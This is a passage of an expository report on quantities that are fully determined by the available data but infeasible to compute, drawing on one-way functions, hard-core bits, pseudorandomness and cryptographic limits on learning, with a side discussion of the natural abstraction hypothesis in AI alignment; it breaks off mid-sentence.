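# Concepts That Are Well Defined but Computationally Out of Reach

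## What does it mean for a concept to be well defined but unusable?

Some quantities are exactly defined, and the available evidence determines their value, yet no person or machine can compute it in a realistic amount of time. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems take to solve, provides the terms for describing them. Cryptographers create such quantities on purpose, because a secret is safe in practice if an eavesdropper would need billions of years to compute it. Philosophers ask whether a pattern that nobody can extract is a real feature of the world. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worry that people may be unable to find the concepts they care about inside a machine's model of the world, even when the model contains everything needed to define them.

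### Abstractions as functions

Here, an abstraction, or concept, is a function that summarizes the state of the world. It takes a complete description of the world, s, and returns a value f(s) that keeps some facts and drops the rest. Two states that differ only in the dropped facts get the same value.

The temperature of a gas is an ordinary example. A litre of helium at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² atoms, and a full classical description of it lists three coordinates of position and three of velocity for each atom. Temperature reduces that list to a single number. For a simple gas like helium, in a container at rest, T = 2K/3k, where K is the average kinetic energy per atom and k is Boltzmann's constant. Countless arrangements of the atoms share one temperature, and for most purposes it doesn't matter which is the actual one. Nobody has to add up the energies either, because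 a thermometer's reading depends on the average energy of the atoms that strike it.

Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers of about 300 digits each, prints the 600-digit product on a card, and throws the primes away. The last digit of the smaller prime is also a function of the world's state. The card alone determines it, because a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, as it is for any large prime, but the card is little practical help in narrowing it further. If the product ends in 1, for instance, the two primes may end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9, so all four digits remain possible for the smaller prime.

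Given enough time, a reader could find the answer by trial division, testing one divisor after another until one goes in exactly. The smaller prime could be as large as about 10³⁰⁰. A machine that tested a billion billion divisors a second would need about 10²⁸² seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but none that would let conventional computers factor a well-chosen number of this size in a practical amount of time. Websites have long relied on this difficulty for security, and many of their public encryption keys contain numbers of about this length.

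The digit is a shorter summary than the temperature, since it takes two binary digits to write down. The length of a summary is separate from the work needed to obtain it, but the two are easy to confuse because everyday concepts tend to be short and to take little work to obtain.

### Bounded learners and polynomial time

A bounded learner is a learner with limited computing time. Every actual learner, human or machine, is bounded. Proving theorems about bounded learners requires a limit that does not depend on current hardware, and the usual choice is polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

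A problem is intractable when an algorithm for it exists but no feasible one does. The formal stand-in for "feasible" is polynomial time. School multiplication meets this standard, since multiplying two 300-digit numbers takes about 300 × 300 = 90,000 single-digit multiplications, and doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the work. Trial division takes exponential time. For a number of n digits, it takes up to about 10 to the power n/2 steps, so every two added digits multiply the work by ten.

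Polynomial time is an imperfect stand-in for feasibility. An algorithm whose running time grew as the hundredth power of the input's length would count as polynomial but be useless, while an exponential one may work perfectly well on short inputs. Also, for any one card, a very fast program exists that outputs the right digit, since one of the four programs that print "1", "3", "7" or "9" and stop must be correct, though nobody knows which. Complexity theorists therefore attach difficulty to a whole family of inputs and ask for one method that works across the family as the numbers get longer. Calling the last digit of the smaller prime intractable means that no feasible method gets from cards of this sort to their digits. This is a claim about the rule, and it applies to a particular card only in so far as the person holding it has nothing else to go on.

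"Unusable" also needs qualifying, because a person can understand the concept perfectly and reason with it. Anyone can see that the digit is odd, and anyone given a candidate for the prime can check it quickly by dividing. But nobody can apply the concept to a new card, either to sort it or to predict anything that depends on the concept.

### Four ways for a concept to be out of reach

People say of many things that "we can't know" them, and the phrase covers at least four different situations.

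Sometimes there is nothing to know. Take the number of clouds over Paris at noon yesterday. Clouds merge and fray at the edges, and nothing about the water droplets settles where one cloud stops and its neighbour starts. The function has no value at the actual state of the world. A meteorologist could lay down a rule for counting, but that would supply a new function in place of the old one. (Some philosophers hold that vague words do have sharp boundaries which nobody is able to detect. On that view the count has a true value after all, and the obstacle is one of evidence.)

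A concept can also be unusable because the available evidence does not determine its value, even though the value exists. Julius Caesar had some exact number of hairs on his head when he died, but we cannot recover it from any surviving trace. Two histories of the world may agree on everything we can observe today and differ on that number, and no amount of thinking will tell us which is true. What the evidence can settle also depends on the instruments used to collect it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post discussed again below, describes two systems that are alike except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The second forms no concept of blue because its camera does not record colour, not because it is less intelligent. A better camera would fix this, just as radio receivers and infrared detectors have let us observe some things we previously could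 not.

In a stranger case, the evidence does fix the value but no algorithm computes it. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine from a computer program's text whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The text determines the answer, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gets it right for every program. Suppose some program H did. Then a programmer could write another program, D, which applies H to D's own text, stops if H outputs "runs for ever", and loops for ever if H outputs "stops". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

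The remaining case is the card with the 600-digit number. The value exists, the evidence determines it, and an algorithm for finding it fits on half a page, but the algorithm takes too long to run. This report is about concepts of this kind, and from now on "out of reach" will refer only to them.

Many problems that are uncomputable in mathematics become computable on finite machines, but only with far more computation than is feasible. The halting problem is an example. Turing's proof that it is uncomputable assumes machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without stopping, and nothing outside disturbs it, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. Whether a program on a real laptop halts is therefore computable in principle. But with eight gigabytes of memory, m is about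 69 billion, and the computation is physically impossible.

Missing evidence causes more confusion in practice, because to the learner it can look the same as computational difficulty. Someone guessing at Caesar's hairs and someone guessing at the digit on the card both do no better than chance, and neither can tell why from the failure alone. More evidence about Caesar would help with the hairs, but more copies of the card would not help with the digit. A faster method or knowledge of one of the primes would make the digit easy to find.

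### Natural abstractions and the cost of doing without them

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offers one explanation, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, for why people use the few functions of the world's state that they do when so many are possible. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that the physical world contains subsystems for which a fairly small summary holds all the information that is relevant far away. It also proposes that most of the high-level concepts people use are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

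Temperature is a good example. Collisions between atoms soon scramble the details of their motion, and only a few totals and averages still affect a distant thermometer. Wentworth also argues that something like this must happen quite often, since scientists could not otherwise predict so much from so few variables. That argument seems right, though it supports the existence of good summaries more than the claim that every capable learner will find the same ones.

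*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the second claim. It argues that when two systems settle on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are similar, and hardly at all because of the world. They need similar senses, surroundings, limits on memory and computing, and goals. With all those conditions added, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

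The critic's best example here is a small game. A player sees a six-by-six grid of black and white squares and moves a cursor that can flip the colour of the square it is on. The score is the number of black squares in the top half plus the number of white squares in the bottom half. One program can play perfectly with a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares. Another can play just as well with two categories, "top half" and "bottom half", and a rule for each. If training heavily penalises long programs, it should produce the program with the categories. Without the penalty, nothing in training favours the categories. The critic offered the game as a thought experiment and trained no such systems, but the lesson hardly depends on a trial, because abstractions save resources and a system with plenty of resources can manage without them. In a variant, the player scores for white squares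 around the rim and black squares in the middle. Even a system that must keep its program short would then be expected to form "rim" and "middle" and to have no use for the two halves.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments under the post, agreeing that systems need similar surroundings to converge but denying that they need similar senses. Humans, for example, came to use the concept of radio waves without being able to see them. The defender allowed that systems with very different senses may need to be quite capable before they converge. The defender also said that a failure to converge across different limits and goals is one of the standard results that would refute the hypothesis, provided that the systems had reason to develop fairly general abilities and did so. The grid game gives a player no such reason, so on this view it is a poor test.

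The defender argued that a very capable system could skip the natural abstractions and, for example, simulate everything at the level of quantum physics, but that this would require exponentially large amounts of computing, data, or both. The defender therefore expected nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions, but did not accept that unnatural ones are simply useless in practice, or that the world is such that modelling it with them is almost impossible.

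Another participant took this to mean that naturalness comes in degrees, with some abstractions requiring less computation than others and learners drifting towards those. The defender preferred to say that reasoning at the lower level is correct but takes a lot of computation, while using an abstraction that does not match the world gives wrong predictions. On this view, "reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions."

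This informal exchange contains no proof that every detour is exponentially long, and no one in it said how to measure the distance between two sets of concepts. The critic reported a proposal from Alex Altair that small changes in a system's goals would barely change its abstractions, while a large shift in them would require exponentially different goals. The critic knew of no work that had carried out this idea.

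Still, the reply changes what "natural" means. If the difference between natural and unnatural abstractions is how much computation it takes to reason correctly without the natural ones, then naturalness depends on computing power as well as on physics. The difference would vanish for a being with unlimited computing time, because it could track every atom at no disadvantage. For any other being, how hard the reasoning is depends on who is doing it. The critic remarks that a tarantula would not acquire the concept of Bulgaria even from lectures on Bulgarian history, while humans acquire it fairly easily.

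The abstractions discussed in the thread all save work. Here the card is easy to read, but the digit that summarizes it is hard to compute, for tarantulas, people and supercomputers alike. The digit can still matter elsewhere in the world. Suppose the person who chose the primes kept them, and will hang a red flag from a window tomorrow if the digit is a 7. The digit then fits Wentworth's definition, because it is a tiny summary that matters far away. But it fails the defender's test of correct reasoning with little computation, because an observer who has only the card, even after studying it all night, can only say that the flag has about a one in four chance of appearing.

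## How can data determine a variable and still hide it?

The product on the card contains all the information about its two prime factors, as the computer scientist Leonid Levin notes in *The Tale of One-Way Functions* (2003). Even if nobody can feasibly recover the factors, the product may still reveal partial information about them. For example, a method might predict the last digit of the smaller prime correctly half the time, rather than a quarter of the time, but be no help with the rest of the prime.

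Cryptographers know how to produce data that determine a variable and still hide it. Suppose a sealed box holds a seed s, a string of 128 bits that its maker chose by tossing a coin. A public program, G, turns the seed into a longer string, G(s), which the box prints on a tape as 1,024 zeros and ones. A lamp behind a shutter is on or off according to one fact about the seed. Anyone may study the tape and the program. If the maker has chosen the program and the fact well, the tape determines whether the lamp is on, but nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can do better than guess.

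### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert on typical inputs. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, gives the standard definition. A function f from strings of bits to strings of bits is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) from x and if, for every polynomial-time algorithm A and every constant c,

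Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] ≤ 1/k^c

for all sufficiently large k. Here x is a random string of k bits, and A may toss coins. In words, any feasible attempt to work backwards has a chance of success that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

Under this definition, A succeeds if it finds any input with the right output, whether or not it is the original x. The probability is an average over random inputs, so a function that is hard to invert only in rare cases does not qualify. Levin imagines a problem whose hard instances take as long to find as to solve. Nobody would ever encounter one, so they would be no use to a cryptographer. The definition also concerns only what happens as inputs grow, so, as Goldwasser points out, a function could satisfy it and still be feasible to invert on 512-bit inputs.

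Multiplication is the most familiar candidate for a one-way function, but it is often easy to invert when the inputs are arbitrary whole numbers. The product of two random numbers is even three times out of four, and it can then be factored as 2 times half the product. The hard cases are products of two primes of similar length. About one 300-digit number in 690 is prime, so two random 300-digit numbers are both prime about once in 480,000 tries. Multiplication is therefore at best a weak one-way function, meaning that it resists inversion on a small but non-negligible share of its inputs.

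Andrew Yao, another cryptographer, showed how to strengthen a function of this kind by multiplying many pairs of numbers separately and requiring the attacker to factor every product. Ten million random pairs will include about 21 pairs of primes on average, and the chance that they include none is less than one in a billion.

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and most of the results below assume that some are.

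### From a hidden input to a hidden bit

A one-way function can reveal much of its input. If f is one-way, so is the function that takes two strings of equal length, u and v, and outputs u and f(v), even though the output reveals half of the input.

Goldwasser gives a less contrived example. Let p be a prime and g a number whose powers, divided by p, leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1. Let f(x) be the remainder when g^x is divided by p. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for recovering x from f(x), but it is easy to tell whether x is even. When f(x) is raised to the power (p − 1)/2 and divided by p, the remainder is 1 if x is even and p − 1 if x is odd. For example, if p = 11 and g = 2, then x = 6 gives f(x) = 9, and 9⁵ = 59,049 leaves remainder 1. For x = 7, f(x) = 7, and 7⁵ = 16,807 leaves remainder 10.

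One-wayness alone implies that some bit of the input is at least slightly hard to predict. *Hardcore Bits*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives a short argument for this. Suppose the input has 1,000 bits and a feasible method predicts each of them with an error rate noticeably below one in a thousand. The chance of an error anywhere is then noticeably below 1, so the method sometimes recovers the whole input, which contradicts one-wayness. But the argument doesn't rule out a method that gets each bit right 99.9% of the time, which would leave the lamp very poorly hidden.

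The box needs a hard-core bit of f. This is a yes-or-no fact B(x) that is easy to compute from x, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guess it from f(x) with probability above 1/2 + 1/k^c, for any constant c, once k is large enough.

Some functions meet this definition for a trivial reason. If f ignores the first bit of x, nobody can predict that bit from f(x), however long they compute, because the evidence is missing, as with Caesar's hairs. *Query complexity lower bounds for local list-decoding and hard-core predicates* (2024) therefore treats a hard-core bit as interesting only if an adversary with unlimited computing power could predict it from the output. One-way permutations always meet this condition because they are one-way functions that rearrange the strings of each length, so no two inputs share an output.

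Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali found the first hard-core bit in 1982, for the powers-and-remainders function above (assuming it is one-way). In the same year Yao showed how to build a function with a hard-core bit from any one-way permutation, by applying it to many short pieces of the input. At practical sizes, though, the pieces were so short that exhaustive search could invert them.

Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found a simpler construction that works for every one-way function. Choose a random string r as long as x and publish it alongside f(x). Then

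B(x, r) = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + x_k r_k (mod 2)

is a hard-core bit of the function that outputs f(x) and r. The 1s in r pick out a random subset of positions, and B is the parity of x on that subset, meaning that it is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s there and 0 otherwise. If x = 10110 and r = 01101, the subset consists of positions 2, 3 and 5. There x has the bits 0, 1 and 0, so the parity is 1.

The subset has to be random. According to lecture slides from MIT, no single predicate is hard-core for every one-way function. Given any fixed predicate B, one can change a one-way function f to output B(x) as well as f(x). The new function reveals B(x) but is still one-way, because a single extra bit could at most double an attacker's chance of success.

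The proof of the theorem converts a good guesser of parities into a method for inverting f. This is easy if the guesser is always right, because the parity of a subset containing only one position is the bit of x at that position, so querying each position in turn recovers x.

Suppose instead that the guesser is right for 80% of subsets. Its errors might fall on exactly those small subsets, so we use random ones. To find the bit at position i, choose a random subset, then add i to it (or remove i if it is already there), and ask the guesser for the parity of both subsets. The correct parities differ exactly when that bit is 1. Both answers are right at least 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many random subsets gives the bit. This method stops working at 75%, where one answer may be wrong in half of all pairs.

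Goldreich and Levin dealt with guessers that are barely better than chance. Any two different strings have the same parity on exactly half of all subsets, so very few strings can match the guesser's answers on much more than half of them. If the guesser is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of subsets, at most 1/(4ε²) strings can fit that well, which is 2,500 strings for a guesser that is right 51% of the time. The algorithm builds candidates bit by bit, using random samples to discard beginnings that cannot lead to a good fit. It then applies f to each surviving candidate and checks the result against the known output. Even a 51% guesser would therefore make f feasible to invert, so no such guesser exists if f is one-way.

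### Data that look like noise

The box's program G should be a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic polynomial-time program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that bounded observers cannot tell from coin tosses. Formally, for every polynomial-time test T and every constant c,

|Pr[T(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[T(u) = 1]| < 1/k^c

for all sufficiently large k, where s is a random seed of k bits and u is a truly random string as long as G(s).

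Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, explains this by counting, using a generator that stretches a 1,000-bit seed into 10 billion bits. For any simple and fast test, the fraction of seeds whose outputs pass is very close to the fraction of all 10-billion-bit strings that pass. One such test is whether gzip, an ordinary compression program, can shrink the string. Gzip almost never shrinks a string of coin tosses, so it almost never shrinks the generator's output either, even though the seed and a short program describe that output completely.

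A one-way permutation f with a hard-core bit b is enough to build a generator. In Levin's description, the generator starts with s, applies f repeatedly, and prints the hard-core bit at each stage, which gives b(s), b(f(s)), b(f(f(s))) and so on. The result looks random because no feasible method can guess any bit from the ones that follow it. All the bits after the first are easy to compute from f(s), so a method for guessing the first bit from them would also guess b(s) from f(s), which no feasible method can do. The same argument applies to each later bit. Yao proved that if no feasible method can predict the bits of a string one after another, the string passes every polynomial-time test.

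The box's tape could consist of 896 such bits followed by the final 128-bit result of applying f. Because f is injective, meaning that it never sends two strings to the same output, the last 128 bits determine the seed, and no two seeds can produce the same tape. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby later proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, even if those functions are not permutations.

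### Full information and a coin flip

The box prints a fresh random string r of 128 bits, not all zero, beside the tape. The concept C is the parity of the bits of s at the positions where r is 1, or C = s₁r₁ + … + s₁₂₈r₁₂₈ (mod 2), and the lamp is on if C = 1. The string r has to be fresh because a hard-core bit is no longer hidden if G itself prints it.

The Goldreich-Levin theorem holds for any function that hides its input, as *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) points out, although it is usually stated for functions whose output is as long as their input. It therefore applies here, where the tape is eight times as long as the seed, because an injective pseudorandom generator hides its input. If someone could feasibly recover seeds from tapes, they could test any string by looking for a seed and running G to check it. Genuine tapes would often pass, but a string of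 coin tosses almost never would, because at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible strings come from a seed.

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the lamp's entropy H(C) is the average uncertainty about its state. Without the tape, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so H(C) is one bit. Given the tape and r, only one seed is possible, so no uncertainty about the lamp remains. The data therefore carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about the lamp, the most any data can carry about a yes-or-no question. But a bounded learner with the same data guesses right with probability 1/2 plus a negligible advantage.

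With unlimited time, one could use that bit by running G on every possible seed until the output matches the tape. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try them all, which is about 10¹³ years, or several hundred times the age of the universe. After a year it would have had about one chance in ten trillion of finding the seed, so its advantage over a coin flip would be tiny but not zero. The search time depends heavily on the seed's length, and the same machine could try all 60-bit seeds in a little over a second.

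The figures for 128 bits hold only if no attack is much faster than exhaustive search. The theorems do not prove this for any particular seed length, because they describe what happens as the seed grows. Designers of practical generators rely mostly on the fact that other cryptographers have failed to break them.

Mojtaba Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, arrives at the same distinction between having information and being able to use it by another route. He studies how much a system must remember if it has to learn before it knows what the question will be. One result, proved in an appendix, compares two observers. One receives a string X of n random bits, and the other receives f(X), where f is a one-way permutation. Each must later give the parity of a random subset of X's bits.

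X and f(X) are equivalent for an observer with unlimited computing power. Both contain the same n bits of information and support the same decisions, and answering every question perfectly requires storing n bits in either case. They are very different for an observer with bounded computing power, who can prepare and answer in time proportional to n when given X. When given only f(X), every polynomial-time method has an average error rate of at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount, even if it stores all of f(X).

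The proof takes only a few lines, because a method that stored f(X) and later answered well would guess the Goldreich-Levin parity better than the 1989 theorem allows. The paper is a preprint, and Soltanalian used language models to explore proofs and draft the text, but this argument is easy to check by hand. It adds little mathematics to the theorem. Its value is in the comparison with Shannon's measure and the decision-theoretic one. X and f(X) are equally good by both measures, and neither accounts for the computation needed to use them.

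In the one-time pad, a method of encryption, the ciphertext alone, by contrast, carries no information about the message. To encrypt a one-bit message m, the sender tosses a fair coin to get a pad bit k and transmits c = m + k (mod 2). If c is 1, then either m was 0 and k was 1, or m was 1 and k was 0. Seeing c doesn't change the odds of either message, so if 0 and 1 were equally likely before, they still are.

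Someone who tried every possible pad on a ciphertext would get every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was sent. Shannon proved that such perfect secrecy requires the parties to share in advance a secret at least as large as the total entropy of their messages.

Suppose a sender encrypts a 1,024-bit message with the box's tape instead of the pad. The sender and receiver then need to share only the 128-bit seed, but the ciphertext rules out almost every message, since at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible messages could have produced it. If the message was chosen at random, the ciphertext carries at least 1,024 − 128 = 896 bits of information about it. An eavesdropper with limited computing time can't use this information, and is no better off than with a true one-time pad, where the ciphertext carries no information about the message.

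### Functions that look random

The tape is a fixed string, but many concepts apply to cases that have not yet come up. Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali extended pseudorandomness to cover these in 1986. A pseudorandom function is a rule F_s that is selected by a short secret s and is easy to compute with s. Without s, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell it from a completely random function, even if the algorithm can query F_s at any inputs it chooses.

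A random function from 128-bit inputs to 128-bit outputs is a table with 2¹²⁸ rows, which would take about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits to write out. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali replaced the table with a tree, built from a generator that doubles the length of its seed. To compute F_s(x), one runs the generator on a 128-bit seed s and splits the output in two, keeping the left half if the first bit of x is 0 and the right half if it is 1. The generator then runs on that half, and the second bit of x determines which half to keep next. After 128 rounds, the remaining half is F_s(x). The tree has 2¹²⁸ endpoints, but reaching any one of them takes only 128 steps. Someone who could tell F_s from a random function without knowing s could also tell the generator's output from random bits at some point in the tree.

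A second box has a keypad. A user types in any 128-bit number x, and the lamp lights if the first bit of F_s(x) is 1. The user can collect a million examples, choosing each x however cleverly, and still predict the result for a new x no better than a coin flip. In a truly random table, the entries already seen give no information about the rest, so a learner who could predict new entries here could distinguish F_s from a random function. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this observation to establish a limit on what learning algorithms can achieve.

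### Hard to evaluate, hard to find, hard to notice

A bounded learner can fail to use a well-defined concept for different reasons. In the examples so far, a key removes the obstacle. A key is a short piece of information that makes an otherwise intractable variable easy to compute.

A concept is hard to evaluate if the learner has its exact definition but cannot feasibly work out its value from the data. For example, the observer of the first box knows G, r and the rule for the lamp, and lacks only the result of the calculation. The key is the seed s, which anyone can confirm by running G once and then use to find the parity with at most 128 additions. The seed saves the work of searching but adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the tape already determined it. The pad bit in a one-time pad is a key in the everyday sense, but unlike the seed, it supplies information that the ciphertext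 lacked.

The seed is a key to only one tape, but some one-way functions have a trapdoor, a single key that makes every output easy to invert. For example, let n be the product of two large primes, and let f(x) be the remainder when x² is divided by n. Anyone who knows n can compute f, and anyone who knows the two primes can also invert it by taking square roots. Michael Rabin showed that without the primes, finding these roots is as hard as factoring n.

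A small example illustrates his argument. If n = 77 and we choose 9, its square is 81, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77. A root-finding method given the 4 cannot determine that we chose 9, because the squares of 2, 68 and 75 also leave remainder 4. If it returns 2, then 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77. If it returns 75, then 75 − 9 = 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. The other two roots, 9 and 68, do not give a factor, so finding one takes two attempts on average.

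A concept is hard to find when a fast rule for it exists but the learner cannot work the rule out from examples. The keypad box is the model case, since applying its rule to a new number takes only 128 short steps. The learner may know that the rule belongs to the family built on the tree and still be unable to tell which of the family's 2¹²⁸ members is in the box. The key is again s, which determines the member and therefore the value at every input, including those nobody has tried.

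A concept can also be hard to notice when the data look like noise and give no hint of a pattern. Suppose someone finds the first box's tape in a drawer. Counting the zeros and ones, compressing the tape and looking for repeated stretches will all give the results expected from coin tosses. Even a finder who suspects that the tape came from G cannot feasibly check. But if somebody shows us the seed, "our eyes are immediately opened", as Shen says, because running G on it reproduces all 1,024 digits. The probability that some seed would reproduce a truly random tape is at most 2⁻⁸⁹⁶.

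These difficulties can occur separately. A quick test shows that the number on the card is not prime, but finding its factors is hard. If the maker rewired the keypad box to keep the lamp dark for every x that begins with 0, a user would soon notice that pattern but still could not predict the lamp for any other x.

Encryption can hide a message from everyone except the people chosen to read it. Goldreich, in *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography*, describes two kinds. In private-key encryption, the parties agree on a secret beforehand and use it both to encrypt and to decrypt, which is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another for decrypting, so strangers can send messages that only the receiver can read. Public-key encryption seems to need a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way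 functions, though the conjectured difficulty of factoring would be enough.

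## What can a learner with limited computing time recover?

An eavesdropper on a public-key system can encrypt any messages she likes with the published key, and each one gives her an example of a ciphertext with its correct decryption. If the system is secure, she can't learn to decrypt other people's messages from these examples, no matter how many she makes. But children learn the word "dog" from examples without hearing any rule for it. Learning theory tries to explain why examples are enough in one case but not in the other.

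### Valiant's model

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, counts a concept as learned when a machine has acquired a program for recognising it without being explicitly programmed to do so. The learner receives random examples of the concept, drawn from a fixed distribution that it does not know. In some versions, it can also ask an oracle whether a case it chooses falls under the concept. Later work usually gives the learner labelled examples of what falls under the concept and what doesn't.

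The learner must, with high probability, produce a program that is right about nearly all cases from the same distribution as its examples, which is why the model is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner need not find the exact rule, but it must run in polynomial time for every rule in a given class and every distribution.

One class that Valiant proved learnable consists of checklists whose items have the form "this feature or that one". In his illustration, a robot that knows such a checklist for elephants calls out "elephant" whenever one appears. Suppose a second robot learns from these calls and records 100 yes-or-no features of everything it sees. It starts with every possible item of this form, about 20,000 in all, and strikes out each item that some elephant fails. It never strikes out an item that is true of all elephants, so it never mistakes anything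 else for an elephant, and after enough examples it seldom rejects a real one. Valiant's general bound guarantees with 99% confidence that wrong rejections fall below 1% after about four million elephants. This takes about 80 billion simple checks, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

The two robots may still disagree about cases that never come up. Valiant accepts this and concludes that a learnable concept is "nothing more than a short program that distinguishes some natural inputs from some others". He suspects that thought experiments about unnatural cases may be meaningless.

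### Few examples, long searches

Learning has two costs, the number of examples and the computing time. A short calculation shows that the number of examples is often modest.

Suppose the learner knows that the rule is one of N candidates, and call a candidate bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad candidate survives all m examples is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). This falls to δ or below once

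m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Because the formula depends on N only through its logarithm, squaring the number of candidates no more than doubles the examples needed. For the keypad box in the previous section, which holds one of 2¹²⁸ rules, the formula gives about 9,300 examples when ε and δ are both 1%. A learner with unlimited time could discard every candidate that disagrees with any example, pick any that remains, and be 99% sure of having a rule that predicts the lamp at least 99% of the time. A bounded learner fails on the same box only because it cannot feasibly search the 2¹²⁸ candidates.

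Valiant observed in 1984 that if good ciphers exist, then some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. An attacker cannot work out even an approximation to a good cipher after seeing how it encrypts messages of the attacker's choice, so the cipher is by definition a rule that nobody can feasibly learn.

### Small rules that nobody can learn

Ciphers and pseudorandom functions are fairly elaborate programs, and simpler rules might be easier to learn. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) looked for the simplest rules that are still hard to learn. They treated the eavesdropper as a learning algorithm.

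One of their constructions uses RSA, a widely used public-key system. The receiver publishes an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two primes. A sender encrypts a number x as the remainder when x^e is divided by N. The receiver recovers x by raising the ciphertext to a secret exponent d, which is easy to work out from the two primes, and again taking the remainder on division by N.

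If N = 33 and e = 7, then d = 3. The message 5 becomes 14, because 5⁷ = 78,125 leaves remainder 14 when divided by 33. In each example, Kearns and Valiant include the ciphertext and its repeated squares, also reduced to remainders, so here the list begins 14, 31, 4, 16. The label is 1 if the message is odd and 0 if it is even. The receiver knows that d = 3 = 1 + 2, and so multiplies the first two numbers on the list. The product, 14 × 31 = 434, leaves remainder 5, which is odd, so the label is 1. With a 600-digit N, the list has about 2,000 entries, and the learner doesn't know which to multiply.

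The squares add no information, since anyone can compute them from the ciphertext. But having them already computed saves the receiver most of the computation. The rest is simple enough to write as a Boolean formula (an expression built from "and", "or" and "not") whose length is polynomial in the length of the input.

Suppose a fast algorithm could learn such formulas well enough to beat guessing by a noticeable margin. The eavesdropper could make up messages, encrypt them, and train the algorithm on the results. It would then correctly predict, noticeably more than half the time, whether an unknown message is odd. Alexi and others had already shown how to turn such a predictor into a method for recovering the whole message, so the algorithm would break RSA. Kearns and Valiant give a similar construction in which a successful learner would factor large numbers.

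Their conclusion also covers finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. It extends to threshold circuits of fixed depth, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network. Each result applies to the class as a whole, so many individual formulas and automata may still be easy to learn. The hard ones are hard on a particular distribution of examples, made up of encrypted messages.

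### Why "in any representation" matters

Earlier results on the difficulty of learning often depended on the form in which the learner had to write its answer. For example, Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that learning rules such as "(a and b) or (c and d)" is NP-hard if the learner must write its answer in the same form. A fast method for learning them would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But the example is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)", a checklist like the ones the elephant-spotting robot learned. The learner can learn such rules in polynomial time if it may answer with a checklist.

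A concept can therefore look unlearnable only because of the notation. This is a serious worry for any claim that a concept is out of reach, because a mind with different basic categories might find it easy. Kearns and Valiant rule this out for their formulas and automata, since their results hold for every notation in which a learned rule can be applied in polynomial time. If RSA is secure, no change of vocabulary, scientific framework or internal architecture would let a bounded learner acquire these concepts from random examples. The dispute over natural abstractions is instead about which concepts different systems will settle on.

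### Parity with wrong labels

A simpler rule appears to be just as hard to learn when some labels are wrong. Each string's correct label is 1 if a secret subset of its positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This is the parity function used in the Goldreich-Levin theorem. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to find the subset.

Here are four examples with four-bit strings.

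| String | Correct label | Label with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 |

If the labels are correct, the subset is easy to find by elimination, because adding two strings position by position (mod 2) also adds their labels. The last two strings add up to 0100 and their labels to 0, so position 2 is not in the subset. Adding 0100 to the first string gives 1000 with label 1, so position 1 is in it. Adding 0100 to the second string gives 0010 with label 1, so position 3 is in it. Adding 0010 to the third string gives 0001 with label 1, so position 4 is in it. The secret subset is therefore positions 1, 3 and 4. For strings of 1,000 bits, the same procedure takes about a billion one-bit operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

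Repeating the elimination with the labels in the right-hand column, where only the last has changed, gives the subset consisting of position 2 alone. This subset fits all four labels but is wrong about every position. With more examples, no subset would fit all the labels, so the learner could tell that some were wrong but not which ones.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the formula for how errors build up. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the sum of s labels is right with probability

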